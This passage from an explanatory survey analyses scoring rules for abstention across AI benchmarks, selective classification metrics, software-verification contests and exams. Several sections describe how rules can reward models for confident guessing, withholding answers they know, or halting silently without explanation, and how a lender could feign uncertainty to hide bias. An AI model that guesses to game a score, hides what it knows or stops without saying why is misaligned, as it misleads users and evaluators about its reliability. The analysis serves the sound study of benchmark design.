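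Bluffing also leads to worse decisions. In the model, the truth is either 0 or 1, the client picks a number from 0 to 1, and the decision is worth 1 minus the squared distance between that number and the truth. If both outcomes are equally likely, a client who knows that the expert has no idea picks 0.5 and gets 0.75, while a client who trusts the expert's guess picks 0 or 1 and gets 0.5 on average.

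Backus and Little suggest peer review as one way to check whether a question was answerable, since other experts can judge this without answering the question themselves. For example, a second forensic examiner could judge whether a smudged fingerprint contained enough detail to match. Later events can also help, as when an election turns out to be so close that nobody could have predicted it. Backus and Little also conclude that where questions are hard, organisations may do better to have experts manage other experts than to judge them by results. Designers of AI tests can build the check in, as Liu and colleagues did with their planted defects.

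All this is theoretical, and it assumes that competent experts can recognise an unanswerable question. If they often fail to, the check penalises honest mistakes as well as bluffing.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

Someone who knows the answer can also claim uncertainty, much as a restaurant with a poor grade can pass for one that hasn't been inspected. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain groups of applicants. Rejecting them outright might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and subjects them to a complicated review or demanding requirements. This deters them from continuing, and the regulator sees few rejections.

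A regulator could respond by counting every referral as a refusal. Lenders would then gain nothing by feigning uncertainty, but honest lenders would also lose their reason to send borderline applications to a human reviewer. A better response would be to find out which referrals reflect real uncertainty.

Checking accuracy doesn't reveal this. The table shows three models before and after Rabanser and colleagues lowered the models' confidence for a chosen group. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The last column gives the gap among cases near the confidence level the manipulation targeted.

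| Prediction and targeted group | Group's share of data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap near the targeted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under-35s with credit scores below 600 who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income above $50,000: married people in professional specialty jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 |
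| Age from a photograph: white male faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of them, but calibration got worse. If a model reports 60% confidence for 100 applicants and is right about 90 of them, it had good grounds to answer in most of those cases. As in Backus and Little's model, the useful check is whether the question could have been answered, and here the evidence is the predicting model's record.

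The proposed audit sorts test cases by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy at each level, because an overall average could miss a gap in a small group of cases. In the loan test, the average error rose by only 2 points, while the gap near the targeted confidence level was over 11 points.

A dishonest lender might give the auditor false confidence scores, and an honest one might not want to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. The audit works as follows:

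- The lender commits cryptographically to one model, so it can't swap in another during the audit.
- The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
- The lender proves that the confidence scores for these cases really came from the committed model.
- The proof shows whether the gap at every confidence level is below a public limit, and reveals nothing else about the model.

The proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. The proof for the much larger model that predicts age from photographs would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

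The audit can miss a targeted group that is rare in the reference data. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference set. Having the lender supply the data would be cheaper, but the auditor would then have to trust the lender to include the people it may be avoiding. Known outcomes for these people are also hard to get, because an applicant who never received a loan has no record of repaying it.

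A lender can fail the audit without being dishonest, since models can become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. Passing the audit also doesn't prove that the lender is fair. If a lender has never collected useful data about a group, its model may be 60% confident about them and right 60% of the time. The audit finds nothing wrong because the uncertainty is real, but applicants from that group still face the extra review.

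## Metrics that combine errors and abstentions

Someone comparing systems that can abstain usually has test cases with known answers, each system's responses and often a confidence score for every prediction. The responses are enough to score the decisions a system actually made. If confidence scores are available, the evaluator can also calculate how the system would have done at every possible confidence cutoff. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

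### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010). To draw it, an evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident, accepts only the first and records the error rate, then repeats this with the first two, the first three, and so on through the whole list.

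Suppose systems C and D each make ten predictions. C gets two wrong, the ones it is most and least confident about. D gets three wrong, which rank fourth, fifth and sixth in confidence.

| Coverage | Selective risk of C | Selective risk of D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
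| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 30% |

The area under the curve is the average of the column, which is 0.303 for C and 0.259 for D. Lower is better, so D ranks ahead of C. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

### What the area hides

Few operators pick their coverage at random. If a clinic needs the system to handle at least 70% of its scans, only the last four rows matter, and the average risk there is about 14% for C and 36% for D. D's lead comes from the first three rows. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Trust, or Don't Predict* that two models with the same area can differ considerably in when they abstain.

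D is also worse than C on more basic measures. It makes more errors, and its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right. The failure AUROC measures the second of these as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for C, which is no better than chance, and 43% for D.

D still does better on the area because the area gives so much weight to C's most confident error. That error counts in every row of the table, as one error out of one, then one out of two, and so on. It adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293, to the area, which is more than D's three errors add together. An error in last place adds 0.01. In a test of 10,000 cases, an error in the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking.

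Some users would want this weighting. A clinic that lets the system handle only the 10% of scans with the highest confidence should prefer D based on these results, though with ten predictions that 10% is a single scan.

A common adjustment, the excess area, is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking by subtracting the smallest area that a system with the same number of errors could have. The smallest possible areas are 0.031 for C and 0.065 for D, which leaves excesses of 0.272 and 0.194. D still looks better, although it ranks its answers worse than C does.

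### Counting errors over all cases

Traub and colleagues propose a correction, the generalized risk, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all cases, including declined ones. This gives the chance that a case ends in an undetected error.

For C, the generalized risk is 10% at every coverage up to 90% and 20% at full coverage, so the area under its curve is 0.11. D's risk is zero for the first three rows, rises to 30% by the sixth and stays there, which gives an area of 0.18. C now scores better than D. Its most confident error contributes 0.10 instead of 0.293, and an error contributes less by the same amount with each step down the ranking. In a test of 10,000 cases, an error in first place contributes twice as much as one in the middle.

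The new area depends on just two quantities. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and s the failure AUROC, then in a large test set

area = (1 − s) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

This is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first has a wrong answer and higher confidence than the second. The area can't exceed 1/2, and a system with random confidence scores gets half its error rate. Raising either the accuracy or the failure AUROC always lowers it. The ordinary area has no such guarantee, as C and D show. (For C the formula gives 0.10, because ten cases are too few for it to be exact.)

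To test whether the choice matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets. The choice changed which three methods came out best on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse ordinary area. It made 446 errors, and four of them produced the first four peaks in its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of the heaviest penalties may have resulted from labeling mistakes.

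Generalized risk also fits decision theory, because an operator can add a penalty for abstaining to it. If the penalty is d per declined case, the expected loss per case is the generalized risk plus d times the share of cases declined. Without the penalty, a system that declines everything has a generalized risk of zero. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve avoids this problem only by averaging every system over the same coverages, regardless of the cutoff each system uses. An operator who knows which coverages are relevant can average over those alone, as Traub and colleagues suggest.

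### One score for right, wrong and unanswered

Metrics based on the area under a curve require confidence scores. An evaluator who has only the responses has to combine the right, wrong and missing answers into a single number, and whether A or B scores better depends on which metric the evaluator chooses.

| Score | A (60 right, 40 wrong) | B (50 right, 10 wrong, 40 unanswered) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
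| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.625 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which stays close to the lower one when they differ. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use it to summarise results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A system that answers a single easy question correctly has perfect accuracy on answered questions, but its F-score is close to zero. Written in counts,

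F = 2 × right / (2 × right + 2 × wrong + unanswered).

In the F-score, a wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unanswered question adds 1, so an unanswered question counts half as much against the score as a wrong answer.

### A threshold that moves with the score

Suppose a system has left a question unanswered and could guess with a chance p of being right. The guess removes 1 from the bottom of the fraction and adds 2, a net gain of 1, whether or not it is right. If it is right, the top gains 2, so on average the top gains 2p. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction exactly when 2p is greater than the fraction itself. Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score when

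p > F/2.

B has an F-score of 0.625, so its threshold is about 31%. A's guesses on the 40 extra questions are right 25% of the time, so making them would lower B's score to 0.60. If the rest of the test were hard enough to put B's score below 0.5, the same guesses would raise it.

Wei and colleagues show only that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. They thank Adam Kalai, lead author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for pointing out the problem. But an even chance is the highest threshold the F-score can set, because F can't exceed 1, and most systems face a lower one. The threshold falls with the F-score, so at an F-score of 0.10, a guess with a 6% chance of being right is worth making.

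In the terms used for exams and other penalties, a system with F-score F has an error penalty λ of F/(1 − F) and a non-response penalty c of half that, so both penalties grow as F rises. For B, they are about 1.67 and 0.83 points.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, had already proved the corresponding result for the ordinary F1 score. F1 rates a classifier that flags items, such as articles on a given subject, by combining precision (the share of flagged items that belong) with recall (the share of belonging items that are flagged). If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to flag items whose probability of belonging exceeds half the best achievable F1. They point out that the decision on one item then depends on all the others. An item with a 10% chance of belonging should be flagged if it is the likeliest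 in its batch, but not if every other item in a large batch has a 50% chance, because the threshold is then close to one third.

They also show that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, gets its best expected F1 by labeling every item positive. Similarly, a system that is equally likely to be right on every question gets its best expected F-score by never abstaining. If it has a 1% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers k of them, its F-score is about 0.02k/(100 + k), which is highest when it answers all 100.

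A fixed penalty for errors avoids the moving threshold. Wei and colleagues suggest one, though they note that its size is somewhat arbitrary. In their 2024 results, such a penalty can reverse the F-score's ranking of two models. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0. With a penalty of one point per error and none for abstaining, GPT-4o would have scored −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude −7.2.

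### Scoring belief in "I don't know"

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response, and all the scores so far ignore those it doesn't give. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, describes two models that each put 40% on the right option of a multiple-choice question. One spreads 59% over the wrong options and leaves 1% for "I don't know". The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the latter more trustworthy and proposes the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) to reflect this:

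DCS = (right − λ × wrong) × (1 − IDK).

"Right" is the probability the model puts on the correct option, "wrong" is the total probability it puts on the wrong options, and "IDK" is the probability it puts on "I don't know". With the default λ = 1, the score ranges from −1 to 1. The model that favours wrong options scores −0.19 and the other scores 0.12.

A simpler score makes the same distinction. If each model picked its response at random according to its probabilities and got one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know", the expected scores would be −0.19 and 0.19. DCS adds only its last factor to this score. Probability on "I don't know" already leaves less for the other options, and the factor discounts them a second time. DCS therefore equals the expected score of a model that gets two independent chances to abstain before its answer counts.

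DCS doesn't change the answer threshold either. Burns proves that when a model's confidence in its best answer exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the usual threshold when errors are penalized and abstentions aren't, the model does better by putting everything on that answer than by abstaining.

DCS also doesn't reward a model for reporting its beliefs accurately. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one of two options. At λ = 1, its expected DCS is 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%, but 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Moving some probability to "I don't know" also scores less than claiming certainty. Below the threshold, the best report puts all the probability on "I don't know". Burns says that DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, since the aim is trustworthy behaviour and not calibrated probabilities. But a model trained to maximise DCS would gain nothing by expressing partial confidence, which DCS was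 meant to capture.

Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing tests and ran six small models on them. On half the tests, every model had a negative average score, which Burns interprets as a strong tendency to hallucinate. The number of possible answers explains part of this. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers and "I don't know" has a DCS of −0.32 when there are four answers and zero when there are two. All six models scored below zero on HellaSwag, which has four answers per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, but above zero on COPA and PIQA, which have two.

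DCS can capture probability on false answers that a score for the top choice misses. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral 7B Instruct scored almost exactly zero when Burns gave 1, 0 or −1 for its most likely response, but its DCS was −0.34 because much of its probability lay on false answers. This difference affects users only if the model sometimes gives a response other than its most likely one. On COPA, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had an accuracy of 0% and still a slightly positive DCS, so a system can gain credit for knowledge that its users never see.

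### Ranking confidence and deciding to abstain

Suppose a programmer halves every confidence score a model reports, so that 90% becomes 45% and 80% becomes 40%. The answers stay in the same order, so both areas and the failure AUROC stay the same. But if the system only answers when confidence is at least 75%, it now declines every question. The areas measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show what threshold the system uses.

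| Metric | What it measures | Effect of a non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | Ranking of confidence | None: it uses every prediction |
| Area under either risk curve | Ranking of confidence and accuracy | None: it averages over all cutoffs |
| Calibration error | Match between confidence and success rate | None, unless the evaluator drops declined cases |
| DCS | Probabilities on right, wrong and "I don't know" | None: it scores probabilities, not the response |
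| Accuracy on answered questions | Answers the system chose to give | Ignored |
| F-score | Answers and decisions to abstain | Half as bad as an error |
| Fixed penalties | Answers and decisions to abstain | Loses c points, against λ for an error |
| Accuracy on all questions | Right answers only | As bad as an error |

Calibration is separate from ranking. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) notes that a model which gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but can't tell one patient from another. It also explains that an accurate selective system may still fail a doctor. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor needs to know about the 30%. Their system therefore withholds predictions whose stated probability looks unreliable, and they evaluate it by plotting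 calibration error, instead of selective risk, against coverage. The area under that curve was 18–25% smaller than with standard methods that withhold the least confident predictions.

A good risk-coverage curve can also depend little on the model being tested. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, and withholding the least confident answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage. Because the pattern was similar for all six, they conclude that abstention matters more for reliability than the choice of model. But a separate program scored confidence for every model by checking each part of a claim against the evidence, so the similarity may partly reflect that shared program. The scores were also uncalibrated, so a cutoff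 of 0.75 didn't mean a 75% chance of being right. An operator with a fixed error penalty would still have to find the right cutoff using cases with known answers.

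## Published rules for blanks, timeouts and silent failures

Organisers of tests and contests usually publish how many points they give for a right answer (R), a wrong answer (W) and no answer (N). The answer threshold is (N − W)/(R − W), which ranges from zero to 94% among the rules compared here. We can work out from the rules which behaviour scores best, but not whether anyone behaves that way.

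### Accuracy grading and SimpleQA

Most benchmarks for language models report accuracy, so their answer threshold is zero. In an article OpenAI published alongside their paper in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would gain about 27 points and give more than 9,900 wrong birthdays.

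They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues' set of short factual questions. SimpleQA counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so anyone can score the same responses under several rules, as in the last two rows of the table.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
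| Score if errors lose 1 point and abstentions 0 | −4 | −51 |
| Score if errors and abstentions both lose 1 point | −56 | −52 |

The older o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy. It answered 51 more questions per hundred but got only two more right, so deducting even a twentieth of a point per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. SimpleQA's F-score also favours gpt-5-thinking-mini. If blanks and errors each lose one point, o4-mini leads by four points.

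This comparison shows how the rule affects the ranking of two finished models. It doesn't show that accuracy grading made o4-mini guess, since the models may differ in other ways besides their willingness to answer. It also counts against a strong version of the argument, in which accuracy grading forces developers to build models that guess, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scores below an older model on accuracy.

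Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess, although evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They add that one good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. They therefore want the most widely used tests to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty, and to give partial credit for appropriate expressions of doubt.

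### The Omniscience score

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made a similar argument when it launched a knowledge test that penalises errors. It limits the argument to facts, because an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing new code. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty for wrong guesses as the test's distinguishing feature.

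Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Its Net Score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A Net Score of zero can mean that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, or that it never answered. A model with more wrong answers than right ones would therefore score higher by abstaining on every question. When the first version came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

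Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original. Artificial Analysis attributes this to removing questions that had become too easy, not to any decline in the models.

The company also publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations, and the index uses the Omniscience responses differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right:

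h = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

With this combination, the threshold depends on the model's other answers. Suppose a model with accuracy a replaces one abstention with a guess.

- If the guess is wrong, accuracy stays the same and the number of wrong answers rises by one, so h rises.
- If the guess is right, accuracy rises, but there is now one response fewer in the bottom of the fraction. The same number of errors is divided by a smaller total, so h rises here too.

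With weights of 10 and 5, and in a large test, a guess with probability p of being right raises the combined score when

p × [2(1 − a) − h] > 1 − p.

If a is 40% and h is 50%, for example, the threshold is about 59%.

The next table applies this to the model with the highest Net Score and the one with the highest accuracy. Carbon's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures, assuming partial answers count as zero in the Net Score.

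| | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Net Score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Points towards the index, out of 15 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Answer threshold | 58% | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that even an answer that is certain to be right lowers the combined score if it replaces an abstention. If Fable answered another 1% of the questions correctly, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.11 through its hallucination rate. The published figures are rounded, so the true effect could be slightly positive, but it is close to zero either way. An extra right answer adds nothing to a model's score when its hallucination rate is twice the share of questions it doesn't get right, and above that point the rule rewards withholding answers the model knows.

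A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so it gets 5 of the 15 points, as many as a model that answers everything and gets half of it right. The published rules for the other eight evaluations give no credit for declining a task, so abstaining can earn at most 5 of the index's 100 points. This fits Kalai and colleagues' complaint that tests which reward uncertainty are outnumbered.

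### When doing nothing already scores zero

A penalty for errors doesn't encourage restraint if inaction scores just as badly. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the evaluations in the index, agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent mustn't break. Artificial Analysis scores a task 0 if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise by the share of objectives completed. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but completes no objectives, so it also scores 0.

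An agent that has achieved nothing therefore has no points to lose by taking a reckless step, but it has more to lose as it makes progress. Suppose a task has four objectives, and the next step will either complete one or break a guardrail. With three objectives complete, the agent has 0.75 points at stake and can gain 0.25, so it should go ahead only if the risk of a break is below 25%. With one complete, it should accept a risk of up to 50%, and with none complete, any risk below 100%.

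Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't part of the index, has a similar gap. Judges pass a task only if it meets every criterion, and any material hallucination reduces its score to zero. If an agent can't find a fact that a criterion requires, leaving the fact out fails the task. Inventing it also fails if the judges notice, but may pass if they don't. The hallucination rule makes inventing a fact less rewarding but gives no credit for leaving it out.

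HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, 272 of which include an image. Artificial Analysis grades models that can't process images on all 1,000 questions, giving them only the text. The prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer, but the reported score is the share of right answers, so a text-only model does best by guessing on questions whose images it can't see.

Prompts can discourage abstention independently of the scoring. In AA-Briefcase, where agents work on simulated business projects, an agent can submit its files or abandon the task and give a reason. The prompt tells it to give up only if the task is impossible, for example because required inputs are missing, and not "to escape difficulty". This is close to the distinction in Backus and Little's model between a question that nobody could answer and one that a particular expert can't. But an agent that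 finds a task too hard may not be able to tell whether the task is impossible.

### When time runs out

SV-COMP is a large yearly contest for software verifiers, which are programs that check other programs for faults. Each verifier receives a program and a property that the program should have. It reports TRUE if the property holds, FALSE if the program can violate it, or UNKNOWN. Under the contest's *Call for Participation*, UNKNOWN also covers crashes, timeouts and running out of memory.

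In SV-COMP, a correct TRUE earns 2 points and an incorrect one loses 32. A correct FALSE earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 16, while UNKNOWN scores 0 (2024 competition report, Beyer 2024, in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*). The competition's 2026 results page still refers to the 2024 proceedings for the scoring.

TRUE and FALSE have the same confidence threshold, 16/17 or about 94%. The thresholds match because missing a fault loses twice as many points as a false alarm, and proving a program correct earns twice as many as finding a fault. A verifier should report TRUE if it is at least 94% sure that the property holds, FALSE if it is at least 94% sure that it doesn't, and UNKNOWN otherwise.

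In practice the threshold can be higher, because the verifier must also provide a witness, which is evidence for its result that another program can check. According to course slides in UNSW's *Software Security Analysis* (2026), which list the same points, a result counts as correct only if at least one such program confirms it. If unconfirmed results earn nothing and only half of a verifier's right results are confirmed, the average reward for being right is halved and the threshold rises to 16/16.5, or 97%.

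A timeout scores the same as a declared UNKNOWN, so a verifier with 90% confidence in its answer and time left loses no points by continuing. It has no reason to stop before it reaches the threshold or runs out of time.

Many comparisons of solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical or mathematical problems, instead use penalised average runtime. A solved problem counts as the time it took, and an unsolved one counts as a fixed multiple of the time limit, often two. Lower scores are better. Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds and two solvers attempt the same 100 problems. Solver G solves 90 in 400 seconds each, and solver H solves 80 in 100 seconds each.

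| Time counted for each timeout | Solver G | Solver H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × the limit | 560 seconds | 480 seconds |
| 10 × the limit | 1,360 seconds | 2,080 seconds |

H wins if the multiple is 2 and G wins if it is 10, with the order changing at 2.8. Average runtime also needs a separate rule for wrong answers. If the organisers treat a wrong answer as unsolved, it counts the same as a timeout, so a solver that is about to run out of time should submit a guess. Disqualifying any solver that gives a wrong answer would discourage guessing.

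AI benchmarks also differ in how they score timeouts and failed attempts. In FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Artificial Analysis grades the code as it stands at the time limit, so unfinished work can still earn points. In GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, the company gives zero for errors and missing attempts. If the connection to a model fails, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times before a person reviews the case, which keeps most technical faults out of the scores.

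A third option is to drop unfinished runs. Liu and colleagues allowed each agent 30 turns in AgentAbstain. Across the 17 models, 83 runs ended without a usable response, and 77 of these had reached the turn limit. The main results leave out every pair of tasks with such a run. When Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the ranking barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.993, where 1 means an identical order). But Claude Opus 4.7, which had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by a fraction of a point, moved ahead of it, 58.2% to 57.4%. GPT-4o, which had 25 pairs with unusable runs, fell from 33.3% to 30.5%.

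### Skipped and unreached questions

Scoring rules rarely deduct as many points for a skipped problem as for a wrong answer, but a mental arithmetic contest for Texas high schools does. Under UIL's *Number Sense Handbook* (2024), contestants have ten minutes for 80 problems. They earn 5 points for each right answer and lose 4 for each wrong answer or skipped problem. Problems after the last one attempted carry no deduction. Any mark in the answer space counts as an attempt, and a crossed-out answer counts as wrong.

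A blank's score therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the last problem attempted. A blank before that problem loses as many points as an error, so the threshold for answering is zero and any guess is better than skipping. Some problems accept answers within 5% of the true value, so a quick estimate has a real chance of being right. For the problem right after the last one attempted, a blank scores zero and the threshold is 4/9, or about 44%.

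A contestant who can't solve a problem may still do well to guess quickly and move on if she can see easier problems ahead. Suppose she has answered the first 50 problems and has no idea about the 51st. If she stops there, she loses nothing. If she goes on, she loses 4 points on the 51st but can earn 5 for each later problem she gets right. One later problem is enough to make up the loss if she is certain to get it right. If she is only 80% confident, each problem has an expected score of 3.2, so she needs two.

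The deduction for skipping may be meant to keep contestants from picking out the easy problems. The UH Mathematics Contest's *Number Sense Exam* (2025) uses the same points and tells students to solve the problems in order. For a contest that requires answers to a set number of significant digits, *Constitution and Contest Rules* gives 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for an incorrect, skipped or illegible one. The threshold for answering is again zero for problems before the last one attempted, but only 2/7, or 29%, for the one after it.

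| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Number sense, before the last attempt | 5 | −4 | −4 | 0% |
| Number sense, next problem after it | 5 | −4 | 0 | 44% |
| Omniscience Net Score | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| SV-COMP, TRUE | 2 | −32 | 0 | 94% |
| SV-COMP, FALSE | 1 | −16 | 0 | 94% |

Surveys such as PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, also have to decide how to treat omitted and unreached questions, and the choice can affect comparisons between countries. Suppose a test has 60 questions. Pupils in one country work slowly, reach 40 and get 30 right. Pupils in another reach all 60 and get 36 right. The second country leads by 60% to 50% if unreached questions count as wrong, but the first leads by 75% to 60% if the organisers ignore them.

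Each rule also rewards a different way of taking the test. If unreached questions count as wrong, pupils do best to fill in every remaining answer before time runs out. If the organisers ignore unreached questions, a pupil who has 75% right so far gains by attempting another only if the chance of getting it right is above 75%, so a pupil can protect a high score by stopping early. Neither rule distinguishes pupils who ran out of time from those who stopped on purpose, because both groups leave a run of blanks at the end of the paper.

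### Credit for silent inaction

Liu and colleagues count silent halts, where an agent holds back without saying so, as failures. To see how much this choice matters, they rescored the same runs, giving silent halts half and then full credit. Their main measure is paired accuracy, the share of task pairs in which the agent acts when it should and holds back when it should. Four of the 17 models show the range of effects.

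| Model | Silent halts, as a share of runs that called for restraint | Paired accuracy, no credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.3% | 40.1% | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

With half credit, the ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with the original. With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809. Claude Opus 4.7, which rarely halts without explanation, dropped from second place to fifth. Kimi K2.5 gained 24.1 points, the largest rise, but moved up only from 16th to 13th because most other models also gained.

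Liu and colleagues rescored existing records, so their results don't show whether agents trained under the full-credit rule would halt silently more often. The rule would reduce the incentive to explain, though. Under the original rule, an agent that holds back scores higher if it says so, but under the full-credit rule an explanation adds nothing to the score when a task asks the agent to change something.

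Full credit also makes it harder to tell restraint from inability. On the tasks that called for holding back, Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 52.1% to 90.6%, which moved it from 13th place to first. But it completed only 64% of the tasks that required action, the lowest share of any model. When Liu and colleagues ran it with different connecting software, that figure rose to 81%, so some of its inaction probably came from the original setup rather than caution. Paired accuracy limits the credit for such failures, because an agent that fails to act on both tasks of a pair still fails the pair.

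## Exams: how people respond when the penalty changes

When an exam stops deducting points for wrong answers, a blank and an error both score zero, so the confidence needed to justify answering falls to zero. Candidates who cared only about their expected score would then answer every question they had time to mark.

### Chile drops its penalty

Chile made this change in 2015, on the national test that controls entry to its most selective universities. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, used the reform to test a long-standing worry that penalties discourage guessing more among women than among men, so that women score lower than men who know just as much.

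The reform reduced a sizeable gender gap in skipped questions. The gender gap in scores also narrowed among highly talented candidates, for whom a few points can decide a place at a selective university.

Every candidate moved to the new rule at once, so no group kept the old one for comparison. An easier exam or better coaching could also change the number of blanks from one year to the next. Comparing men with women removes the effect of any change that affects both equally, but not one that affects women more, such as teachers starting to urge cautious girls to guess. The Chilean evidence has the great advantage of coming from a real exam with a university place at stake.

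The gap shrank but didn't disappear, although nobody could gain points by leaving a blank under the new rule.

### Blanks when errors carry no penalty

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 102 people 20 history questions each, under a symmetric rule that awarded a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or a blank. A guess could not lower their score, and they left only one of the 2,040 questions blank.

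Outside the laboratory, people are more likely to keep skipping questions when errors carry no penalty. Baldiga cites a 1991 study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai of high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when there was no penalty and everyone was instructed to guess. Rosich, Suárez and colleagues describe a Uruguayan training programme whose online entrance exam also deducts nothing for errors. Women still leave more questions unanswered than men, which lowers their chances of admission.

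Time may explain part of the difference. Baldiga's participants worked at their own pace, while a candidate in a timed exam may never reach the last page. But marking random answers on that page takes only seconds, so a candidate who wanted every point would do it before time ran out. Baldiga's participants may also have been unusually good at following the rule. They came from the subject pool of a laboratory at Harvard Business School, and about 40% were students at elite universities. The Jerusalem candidates probably knew the rule too, since their instructions told them to guess.

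### A quarter of a point

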